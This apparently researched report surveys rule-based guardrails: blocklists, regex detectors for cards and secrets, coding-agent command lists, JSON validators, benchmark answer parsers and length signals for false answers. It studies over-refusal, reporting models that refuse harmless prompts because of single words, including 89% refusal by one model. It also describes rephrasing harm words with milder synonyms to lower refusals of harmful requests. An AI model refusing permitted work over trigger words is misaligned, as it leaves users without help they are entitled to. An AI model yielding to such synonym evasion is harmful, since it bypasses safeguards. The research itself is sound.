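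### Measured error rates on Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming site, is unusually easy to test from outside because a researcher can open a channel that nobody else sees and post messages in its chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets through AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, with its hate filters at the strictest setting.

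Twitch describes AutoMod as machine learning, but the researchers suspect that a blocklist runs in front of it, because some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod and most of these contained specific slurs. The results therefore apply to a mixed system rather than a pure blocklist, though the researchers' later tests show that it depends heavily on particular words.

| Test set | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
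|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. Across all four sets, the odds of a message being hateful were only about 1.4 times as high among blocked messages as among all messages. Overall, 56% of the messages AutoMod blocked were hateful, but the test sets contained far more hate than an ordinary chat would.

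The test data probably inflate the false positive rate, so a typical Twitch channel would presumably see fewer than 16% of its harmless messages blocked. For SBIC, the researchers counted a comment as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness score, so some of the "harmless" comments that AutoMod blocked were probably offensive to at least one annotator. DynaHate contains harmless messages that people wrote specifically to fool a classifier. The low recall is harder to attribute to the test data, because recall on SBIC is measured only on comments that annotators unanimously considered hateful.

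Smaller tests show how much AutoMod depended on specific words. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Next, they picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences around them, some of them educational or supportive. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, even though Twitch's guidelines allow such words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. Because the researchers chose phrases that were likely to cause trouble, these figures don't estimate how often AutoMod blocks harmless chat, but they do show that it usually blocked messages containing a sensitive phrase even when the context was harmless.

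The third test used 50 sensitive phrases, disguised by changes such as added spaces and altered spelling. AutoMod had blocked every phrase in its original form, but it blocked only 4% under some disguises. It still caught a few very common slurs in every disguise except reversed spelling, perhaps because someone at Twitch had prepared for them.

Commercial moderation services show a similar pattern. Shukla and colleagues cite an audit by Hartmann and colleagues (2025), which found that many of these services missed implicit hate, blocked reclaimed slurs and often relied on group names such as "black". The Twitch audit covers only English, so it does not show how much worse the results become when a list is applied to a language it was not written for.

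### When the model itself reacts to a word

Replacing the blocklist with a model trained to refuse harmful requests reduces the problem with single words but does not remove it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look dangerous but aren't. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, refused 89% of the benchmark's hardest harmless prompts.

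Researchers took harmless prompts that each model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop came from the particular word and not from rewording in general. In these models a word only makes refusal more or less likely, whereas a blocklist blocks every prompt that contains a listed word.

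Adding words can have a larger effect. When the researchers appended an unrelated harm word to harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. The models should have refused these requests anyway, but they did so because of the added word rather than the request itself. On harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, appending the ten words with the strongest effect raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words. Many people would also be wary of a cake recipe request that ended in a slur, so the synonym test is the better measure of overblocking.

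This sensitivity also helps people who want harmful answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that named the harm in a harmful prompt with a milder synonym, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, although the answers became only slightly more harmful. About a quarter of these prompts had no milder synonym because the harm was in a word such as "bomb" or "self-harm". Other language models judged both the refusals and whether each synonym kept the meaning, so a human check could change the exact numbers. The researchers tested only open models, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind the main commercial chatbots.

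Training can create this kind of reaction directly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with 256 harmful queries and five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each version of the training data included explicit refusals only in the roughly 51 responses to queries containing one chosen keyword. The other responses explained the problem without a refusal statement. The trained models then complied less often with harmless queries that contained the chosen keyword, while their behavior on other queries hardly changed. About fifty examples were enough to teach a model something like a blocklist entry.

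Word lists can also distort the measurement of refusals. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) detects refusals of harmless queries by searching the answers for set phrases. The list includes sensible phrases such as "I cannot assist", but also "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee". If one match is enough, an answer that tells a user where he can legally park is counted as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge, and found that its verdicts closely matched those from repeated runs and from a second judge.

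### What blocklists do well

Blocklists work best when the operator wants to ban a specific string. If a company forbids its chatbot from ever printing an unreleased product's code name, printing the name is itself the violation, so the filter doesn't rely on a proxy. Only misspellings and paraphrases can get past it. A children's service might reasonably treat a few slurs the same way and accept that it will also block people who quote them.

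A list is also much easier to inspect than a trained model. An operator can read 10,000 entries, count the hits on each one and delete those that mostly block harmless text. To find which words moved Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal, Zhang and colleagues had to run 71,583 words through the model and measure its internal state each time, and the other seven models each needed a separate ranking. Being able to inspect the list mainly helps whoever holds it. Users had to work out the ChatGPT names and the HERMES.md rule by trial and error, which was possible because a fixed rule gives the same result on every trial.

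Operators can correct a list quickly. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" about a week after Reddit users began asking about it, and on a service like Microsoft's the change itself takes only minutes. A bad entry takes effect just as fast. An operator can reduce that risk by first running each new entry in a mode that only logs matches, as AWS's word filter allows, and reading a sample of them before turning on blocking.

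## What do regular expressions and format validators check reliably?

Blocklists work best on an exact string, such as an unreleased code name. Regexes extend this advantage to strings that share a format. An ordinary IP address, for example, is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. A regex for that format finds every address in standard notation, regardless of context, but it also flags the software version 10.2.0.4. When a target is defined by its format, a well-written rule usually misses little, and most of its errors are false matches on other strings that look the same.

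### Payment cards

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a system that replaces personal data in a prompt with stand-ins before the prompt reaches a chatbot. One of its patterns for card numbers, `\b\d{13,19}\b`, matches any unbroken run of 13 to 19 digits. It matches nearly all payment card numbers, but also many order numbers and parcel-tracking codes.

A checksum removes most of these false alarms. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that the number passes the Luhn check, which the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn devised in 1954 to catch typing errors. Suppose a shop builds its order numbers from the date and a counter, and one of them is 2026 1205 0048 3179. The check leaves the last digit unchanged and, moving left, doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, both changed and unchanged.

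```
Order number:    2 0 2 6   1 2 0 5   0 0 4 8   3 1 7 9
After doubling:  4 0 4 6   2 2 0 5   0 0 8 8   6 1 5 9
Total:           60
```

The Luhn checksum for payment card numbers doubles every second digit from the right and adds the digits of any two-digit result, so a 7 becomes 14 and then 5. A number passes if the total of all its digits after this step is a multiple of 10, so an order number can pass as a payment card. Exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a million 16-digit order numbers still produce about 100,000 false alarms.

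Checking issuer prefixes narrows the search further. Visa numbers begin with 4, and Mastercard numbers begin with 51 to 55 or with 2221 to 2720. Together these prefixes cover a fifth of all 16-digit strings. If order numbers were random digits, the check would cut 100,000 false alarms to about 20,000, but real order numbers aren't random. This shop's order numbers for 2026 begin with 2026, which no Visa or Mastercard number does, so the prefix rule clears all of them. A shop whose order numbers all begin with 4 gets no benefit from checking for Visa's prefix.

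An operator can also require a word such as "card" or "expires" near the number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) instead uses context to rule out matches. After its regexes find a possible phone number or IP address, additional rules check the surrounding text for mentions of part numbers, ISBNs or similar identifiers.

The table below shows the results of applying the checks one after another to a million random order numbers and 1,000 real Visa and Mastercard numbers. The context-word rates are invented, with "card" appearing near 2% of the order numbers and 90% of the real card numbers.

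| Rule | Order numbers flagged | Cards found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| and passes the Luhn check | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| and has a Visa or Mastercard prefix | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| and has "card" nearby | 400 | 900 | 69% |

The checksum and prefix checks don't reduce recall here because every correctly typed card number passes them. Requiring a context word lowers recall, since some people paste a card number with no explanation. This requirement could also work much worse than in the table, because order confirmations often mention the card the customer paid with.

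The value of the extra checks depends on what happens after a match. *Veil-Then-Reveal* includes card patterns that skip the Luhn check to catch forms that its trained model may miss. Wrongly masking an order number does little damage because the replacements are reversible. A filter that blocked the whole message would be unusable with the same pattern.

### Fixed formats, names and addresses

Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, detects personal data using regexes for fixed formats and a trained model called spaCy for names and places. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared it with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data in a text. They made 560 messy English texts, with typos, slang, abbreviations and missing punctuation, by filling templates with invented people and numbers.

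| Type of data | Presidio's recall | Qwen's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 100% | 92% |
| IP address | 100% | 86% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 99% |
| Email address | 95% | 94% |
| Phone number | 76% | 100% |
| Payment card | 70% | 54% |
| Person's name (spaCy in Presidio) | 95% | 78% |
| Location (spaCy in Presidio) | 46% | 47% |

Presidio's regexes did best on the most rigid formats. They missed email addresses such as "john at gmail dot com", phone numbers with extensions, and card numbers with unusual spacing. A developer can add patterns for these forms, but nobody can write a regex that covers all surnames or towns.

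The perfect recall for dates of birth is misleading because Presidio flagged almost anything that looked like a date, including the bare numbers 6574 and 79327. Only 49% of its hits were dates of birth, and even a pattern that matched dates perfectly couldn't distinguish a date of birth from a delivery date.

Qwen made mistakes that a regex can't make. It labelled 4788861015819951 as a Social Security number, although those have nine digits and this number has 16, starts with Visa's prefix and passes the Luhn check. The wrong label may not matter for redaction, because a tool that masks both types hides the number anyway. Similarly, Qwen often included a town in a longer street address instead of listing it as a location. The table therefore understates how much personal data Qwen would hide. The low scores for locations are also partly due to the test data, which contains invented towns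 such as "Kellieborough" that no model has seen. Qwen2.5-3B is small and old by 2026 standards, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best language models can do.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that trained detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much harmless traffic. It compares recall with every detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its own definitions of personal data, and in 9 of 14 under the benchmarks' original labels. In some cases, changing the definition changed which detector had the highest recall, which is much less likely to happen with a target that has a checksum.

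### Leaked passwords and keys

Many software companies issue access keys in a fixed format. Some AWS keys, for example, begin with "AKIA". Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two widely used scanners, search code for these formats so that developers can remove a key before somebody abuses it. As with card numbers, many matches are harmless, because programmers put dummy keys in documentation and tests.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses a public data set built by running 761 regexes over 818 public code repositories. The regexes found 97,479 candidate secrets, but human reviewers judged only 15,084 of them to be real, a precision of 15%. Rahman and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o candidates with about 200 characters of surrounding code and a few labelled examples. It reached 93% precision and 95% recall on a sample in which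 half the candidates were real. With the original mix of candidates, the same error rates would give a precision of about 72%, compared with 15% for the regexes alone.

A newer comparison, *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), covers issue reports, the public messages in which users describe software bugs and often paste in logs. It used the same 761 regexes to find candidates and CodeBERT, a small model trained on code and English, to judge each one in context.

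| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 761 regexes alone | 7% | 100% |
| Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| Regexes, then CodeBERT | 92% | 93% |
| Regexes, then CodeBERT, on 178 other repositories | 51% | 87% |

The regexes have perfect recall only because the researchers built the test set from their matches, so it contains no secrets that the regexes missed. The last row is a better guide to how the trained classifier performs on new projects, and nearly half of its alerts there were false. Gitleaks and TruffleHog might also have done worse on those projects, so the table doesn't show that the classifier lost its advantage. The combination is fast enough to use, since the whole check took roughly 200 milliseconds, of which CodeBERT took about 10.

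Recall looks much worse when researchers gather the secrets without relying on regexes. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) used a language model and manual review to collect 194 credentials from one organization's web pages. The best scanner that only reads the page code found 36.6% of them, and the best one that also examines the running page found 77.8%. None of the nine scanners found the 27 credentials that only manual review had turned up. Some credentials were encrypted until the page ran, so the page code didn't contain a string that a regex could match. Others were ordinary passwords, which have no fixed form. Gorijala developed one of the scanners. The organization also relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the figures could be quite different at other companies.

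A regex can miss a key with a fixed form if it handles the key's edges badly. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from the rules of Mishra's own scanner and varied the text around them. Across 24 rules, the right rule fired at least 99.7% of the time in ten ordinary settings, but only 52% of the time when the key ended in a hyphen. Several of the regexes end in `\b`, which requires a boundary between a word character and something else. Neither a hyphen nor the quotation mark after it is a word character, so there is no boundary and the match fails. The practical effect is smaller than this drop in detection, because most keys don't end in a hyphen. If the last character is random, one key in 64 for the email service SendGrid ends in a hyphen and goes unreported.

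Gitleaks had a different fault. Its rules for six of the nine key types it recognized accepted only certain characters after the key. It reported an AWS key in quotation marks but missed the same key before a comma, a closing bracket or the "&" in a web address. The projects' own tests, which put every key in a conventional position, did not catch these bugs. Mishra's first repair caught the keys that ended in a hyphen, but two rules then stopped matching keys followed by a hyphen.

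False alarms vary so much between projects that a ranking of scanners on one set of code may not hold on another. On three outside projects, Mishra counted 12 false alarms from Gitleaks and 27 from TruffleHog. On ten popular repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 635 from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog, which reverses the order. *Argus* also found that a few rules caused most of TruffleHog's false alarms, so an operator may be able to prevent many of them by rewriting or disabling those rules.

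### Commands in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, and many check each command against lists of allowed and forbidden text. Published error rates for these checks are scarce, so arguments for one design over another are based mainly on how command shells work.

The same shell command can be written in many ways, so a rule that forbids `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, misses the equivalent `rm -r -f`. A rule that allows anything beginning with `git status` also allows `git status; rm -rf build`, because the semicolon starts a second command.

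Allowing only exact, complete commands is safer because the user must then approve any unfamiliar spelling before it runs. But users will also get many approval requests for harmless commands, and may start approving them without reading. Exact matching also doesn't determine what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and the agent may have just rewritten that script. A rule can reliably recognize the command, but the possible damage depends on which files and accounts the command can reach, so restricting that access protects better than adding more spellings to a list.

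### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Format validators have the same strength and blind spot. Suppose a company uses a model to read this sentence: "Invoice 2207, dated 3 November 2026, for 1,250 euros, is due in 30 days." The company's schema, a description of the structure its software needs, requires an invoice number, a due date and a numeric total. Here are four possible outputs.

```
A  {"invoice": "2207", "due": "2026-12-03", "total": 1250
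B  {"invoice": "2207", "due": "2026-12-03", "total": "1250 euros"}
C  {"invoice": "2207", "due": "2026-11-03", "total": 1250}
D  {"invoice": "2207", "due": "2026-12-03", "total": 1250}
```

Output A has no closing brace, so it doesn't parse. Output B parses but doesn't fit the schema, because the total is text. Output C parses and fits the schema, but it gives the invoice date as the due date. Only D is fully correct. A validator accepts C and D and rejects A and B, even though A and B contain the right date and amount. If the company pays its bills automatically, C causes it to pay a month early with no error message.

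*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often output that fits a schema contains wrong values. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the output with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but 82.5% of its values matched and 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. The best model for values, GLM-4.7, reached 83.0%. Records fail more often than values because one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. If each value is right 82.5% of the time and errors are independent, a record with four values is entirely right 46% of the time.

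The scoring is strict, so these figures exaggerate the number of harmful errors. A model that answers "United States" where the answer key has "American" gets no credit, and neither does one that lists the right items in a different order. Under a score that gives credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 reached 88.7%. Some mistakes are serious, though. One meeting transcript gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". Meeting transcripts were the hardest source, with no model getting more than 23.7% of the values right.

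Bigger schemas give models more chances to make errors. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests how well models fill schemas of up to hundreds of fields from PDF documents. In one subject area, 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate was 12.5%.

A validator catches a larger share of failures with small models. *VAREX* (2026) found that format failures, rather than misreading, cause most errors in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some of these models return a copy of the schema instead of the document's contents. In those models, this failure rose from 2–3% with simple schemas to 68–69% with schemas that define a structure once and refer back to it. One model with 2 billion parameters was 91.5% accurate when its format was right. As models improve, they make fewer of the errors that a validator can detect, and the remaining errors are mostly wrong values. An operator who sees the rejection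 rate fall to almost zero could wrongly conclude that the data are correct.

Rules can still catch some wrong values if the data contain redundancy, as a card number does. A program can check that the lines of an invoice add up to its total, or that the due date on an invoice with 30-day payment terms is 30 days after the invoice date. A due date on its own can be checked only against the source text.

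### Does asking for a format lower accuracy?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested some developers' suspicion that models reason worse when they have to answer in JSON. It compared three levels of restriction: a strict JSON mode, written format instructions, and free text converted in a second step. For most models, converting the text afterwards gave nearly the same accuracy as free text. Stricter formats tended to hurt performance on reasoning tasks. But JSON mode clearly helped Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a medical classification task, and the researchers suggest this was because it limited the possible answers.

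In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from .txt, a company that sells structured-output software, Kurt rejected the conclusion and argued mainly that the comparison was unfair. If the structured and unstructured runs use different prompts, a difference in accuracy may come from the prompts. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but later tests support part of it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They asked ten models for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the format. On mathematics, science and logic problems, the request alone lowered the average accuracy of the six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Enforcement usually added a smaller loss. The effect was already present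 without enforcement in 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format where it was statistically significant. Three of the four recent commercial models did slightly better on average when asked for a format. Enforcement could still greatly reduce accuracy in particular cases. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the provider enforced XML, but gained 2 when it enforced JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reported more favorable results. In their tests of open models, enforcing the output format gave equal or better accuracy than not enforcing it when the prompt and expected format were the same. In one test, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names. Each model reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Enforcing the format in the second step raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

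They also prove that enforcing a format can't lower the probability of a correct answer, assuming that the format permits that answer and the reasoning stays the same. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and would now write the correct answer with probability 60%, a wrong answer in the right format with probability 20%, and something in the wrong format with probability 20%. Blocking the wrong format leaves the first two in the same proportion, which raises the correct answer's probability to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. In general, enforcement divides the correct answer's probability by the total probability of outputs in the right format, which is never more than 1. The proof doesn't cover formats that change or prevent the reasoning, which was the original worry.

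The two 2026 papers also score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format, so enforcing the format raises scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer even when the format is broken, which removes most of that benefit. The first method suits a developer whose software crashes on bad JSON, and the second suits a researcher who wants to know whether JSON impairs reasoning.

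Many of the larger accuracy losses occur because the format leaves the model too little room to reason before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems, and the model solved 60% when it reasoned in free text. Accuracy was 9 points lower in the provider's JSON mode, a difference that could be due to chance, and 26 points lower with elaborate JSON instructions. When the researchers forced the model to reply with a function call (a structured request to another program), accuracy fell to 10%, because in practice it filled in the answer without reasoning first. A schema whose first field is the final answer creates the same problem for any model that hasn't already reasoned.

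Room to reason doesn't fully explain how enforcement affects results. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model from 0% to 75% but cut the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. A drop that large in a capable model is a good reason for developers to test their own combination of model and software before relying on an average.

For most uses, it is practical to let the model reason first and format the result afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy, whether the model uses a second pass or a hidden reasoning stage. Current leading models usually have a hidden reasoning stage, but many of these tests ran with it turned off, so they probably overstate how much accuracy these models lose.

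### Answer parsers in benchmarks

Grading programs cause part of the apparent loss from formatting. In the mathematics test, Lee and colleagues found that their grading rules kept missing correct answers inside format markup, so they used a language model as the grader instead. The same problem had already distorted one of the best-known public rankings of open models.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes what went wrong with the company's leaderboard, which tested models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems after showing them five worked examples. Every answer had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A parser extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the solution.

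Each step could reject a correct answer, which in guardrail terms is a false positive. If a model wrote "So it's 1/9" instead of the required sentence, the parser extracted nothing. It couldn't convert "100%" or many intervals or matrices, and when comparing answers it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

Hugging Face replaced the parser with its own more flexible program, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra, at 8.27 points, because answers there are often sets or matrices.

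The old parser distorted the ranking because its errors fell mostly on certain model families. With the new parser, scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, and the old parser couldn't read that. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and Qwen derivatives took almost all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

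The old parser favored models that copied the closing sentence from the examples, whether or not they were better at mathematics. Models that habitually boxed their answers lost points for it. Anyone who used the ranking to choose a model for mathematical work was therefore partly selecting for copying that sentence. The same kind of parser can also be used to compute rewards in training.

Math-Verify can also misgrade answers, because a more lenient parser can pass answers that it should reject. For example, it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which a strict examiner might mark wrong. Hugging Face reports how many previously rejected answers the new parser accepted but not how often it accepted wrong ones, so some of the 4.66-point gain could come from wrong answers marked correct. Nearly all of the examples it gives are plainly correct answers, which suggests that most of the gain is real.

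## What does the length of an answer reveal about its quality?

Researchers who compare the length of language models' answers with their accuracy usually find that false answers are longer on average than true ones. A minimum length, which treats short answers as poor ones, would therefore tend to block true answers more often than false ones. How well length predicts errors depends heavily on the model and the kind of question, and part of the effect comes from hard or broad questions, which produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

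### Length against purpose-built detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared simple length statistics with several detectors of false answers. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets covering search queries, trivia and reading comprehension. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as false.

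They scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random true one. Suppose three true answers have 3, 5 and 12 words, and two false answers have 8 and 20. The false answer is longer in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so length has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below that for length means that false answers are usually shorter.

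| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Spread of lengths over ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

These are averages over the three datasets, with five example answers in each prompt. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Length-normalized entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token, while Eigenscore and eRank analyze its internal states.

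On Mistral, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy. The spread of lengths did better than average length on Llama but was the worst signal on Mistral, so an operator would have to know in advance which length statistic suits the model. The length of a single answer, which takes almost no computation, ranks a false answer above a true one in only about two out of three pairs.

Some detectors may partly be measuring length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

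Length also distorted earlier tests of these detectors. Many researchers had marked an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", a correct 20-word sentence containing "Paris" scores only about 0.1, so it is marked false because it is long. This makes any detector that reacts to length look better than it is. When Mistral answered the search queries without examples in the prompt, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures in the table use the judge, so they avoid this error.

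### Why would false answers run longer?

*The Illusion of Progress* suggests two causes. A model may add context and elaboration to keep a false answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to more mistakes.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether early errors snowball into later ones in biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They put false facts into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The errors had little effect on the accuracy of the rest. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence and rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across all the sentences after the first. Snowballing could still matter in smaller models, or when a model has to defend a wrong answer.

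Refusals may be a more mundane explanation for part of the link between longer answers and errors in the quiz results. The prompts asked for concise answers, and a correct answer to a trivia question is often one or two words. "I don't have enough information to answer that" is eight, and the researchers counted such refusals as false.

### More claims, more chances of error

Longer texts also make more claims, so they are more likely to contain at least one error. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a text with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error and a text with twenty has a 64% chance, even though the individual claims are equally likely to be right in both.

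*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty with a plain token count. In one of its datasets, RAGTruth, models wrote summaries, answers and descriptions from supplied material, and human annotators marked any content that the material didn't support. A response counted as false if it contained even one marked passage. For Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, the share of false responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Token count predicted false responses with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure reached 0.69.

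By the same arithmetic, six times as many claims would raise the share from 27% to 85% with no change in accuracy per claim. The rise therefore doesn't show that sentences in long responses are less reliable. Length may also partly reflect the task, if describing a table of data takes more words and leads to more invention than answering a question.

When Agnimo and colleagues compared responses within the same fifth, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Some of that drop is unavoidable because responses within a fifth differ less in length. AUROC also varied between datasets. Averaged over three models, it was 0.69 on RAGTruth, 0.61 on short factual questions and 0.49 on long encyclopedic answers. Over 99% of Llama 2 13B's long answers hit a 256-token limit, so their lengths barely differed.

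A false answer can easily be as long as a true one, so a length rule can't detect one wrong date in an otherwise sound sentence. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, had models make one unsupported change to an answer, such as a different name or date, and then matched true and false answers by word count. Length had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, as the matching guarantees, but perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91. With only one retrieved passage, however, perplexity's AUROC fell as low as 0.20 in one test, because the models assigned high probability to their own unsupported answers.

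### Chest X-rays and the type of question

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports some of the strongest results for length. The study gave six models three tasks for each of 856 chest X-rays: describe the findings, suggest possible diagnoses, and say whether one particular finding was present. Answers that invented or missed a finding averaged 1,297 characters, while those without such errors averaged 402. Length alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and 0.908 for the best single model.

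The researchers also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an error from one or more features. A model using only length reached 0.843. Adding the stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the X-ray raised this to just 0.858, and Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. (A regression on length alone should rank answers in the same order as length itself. The gap between 0.843 and 0.782 probably means that the regression covered a different set of answers.)

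Much of that risk comes from the type of question. The two open tasks produced longer answers than the narrow yes-or-no questions, and more of those answers contained errors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 21% of its answers to narrow questions, 96% of its descriptions and 97% of its diagnoses. Those rates imply that, for this model, flagging every answer to an open task without reading it would give an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.898 for length. Adding the type of question to the regression presumably helped so little because length already indicated it.

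Within each type, length was less useful. Its AUROC was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for narrow questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. The complexity of the X-ray mattered much less than the type. Among images with a similar number of findings, the AUROC stayed between 0.765 and 0.798.

Wang and Li propose sending answers above a certain length to a human reviewer. Their best threshold, 745 characters, catches 68.7% of the answers with errors and has a false positive rate of 10.7%. Its precision is about 94% in their data, where 72% of answers contain an error. If only 10% of answers contained an error and both rates stayed the same, precision would be 42%.

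The threshold also fails for one of the six models. BiomedCLIP selects findings from a fixed list, and its answers averaged at most 128 characters on every task. Nearly all of them would pass, although 62% contained an error. Among the models that write free text, the longest answers didn't always have the highest error rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote descriptions averaging 2,084 characters and made errors in 87% of them, while the open model InternVL2 averaged 1,609 characters and made errors in 97%.

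### Reasoning length

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Comparing several chains for the same question is a cleaner test of length, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open models each answer every question 20 times. They compared the answers from the shortest thinking chain, the longest chain and a random one, leaving out chains that never finished. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

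| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest chain was clearly the worst choice for every model. The shortest chain's advantage over a random one was smaller and sometimes disappeared. On the AIME 2025 competition, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones. On the HMMT competition, R1-32B scored 36.7% with its shortest chains and 38.3% with random ones. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and neither reversal is strong evidence that short chains are worse there. On 198 difficult science questions, the shortest chain beat a random one by at most 4 points, and for R1-670B it was slightly worse.

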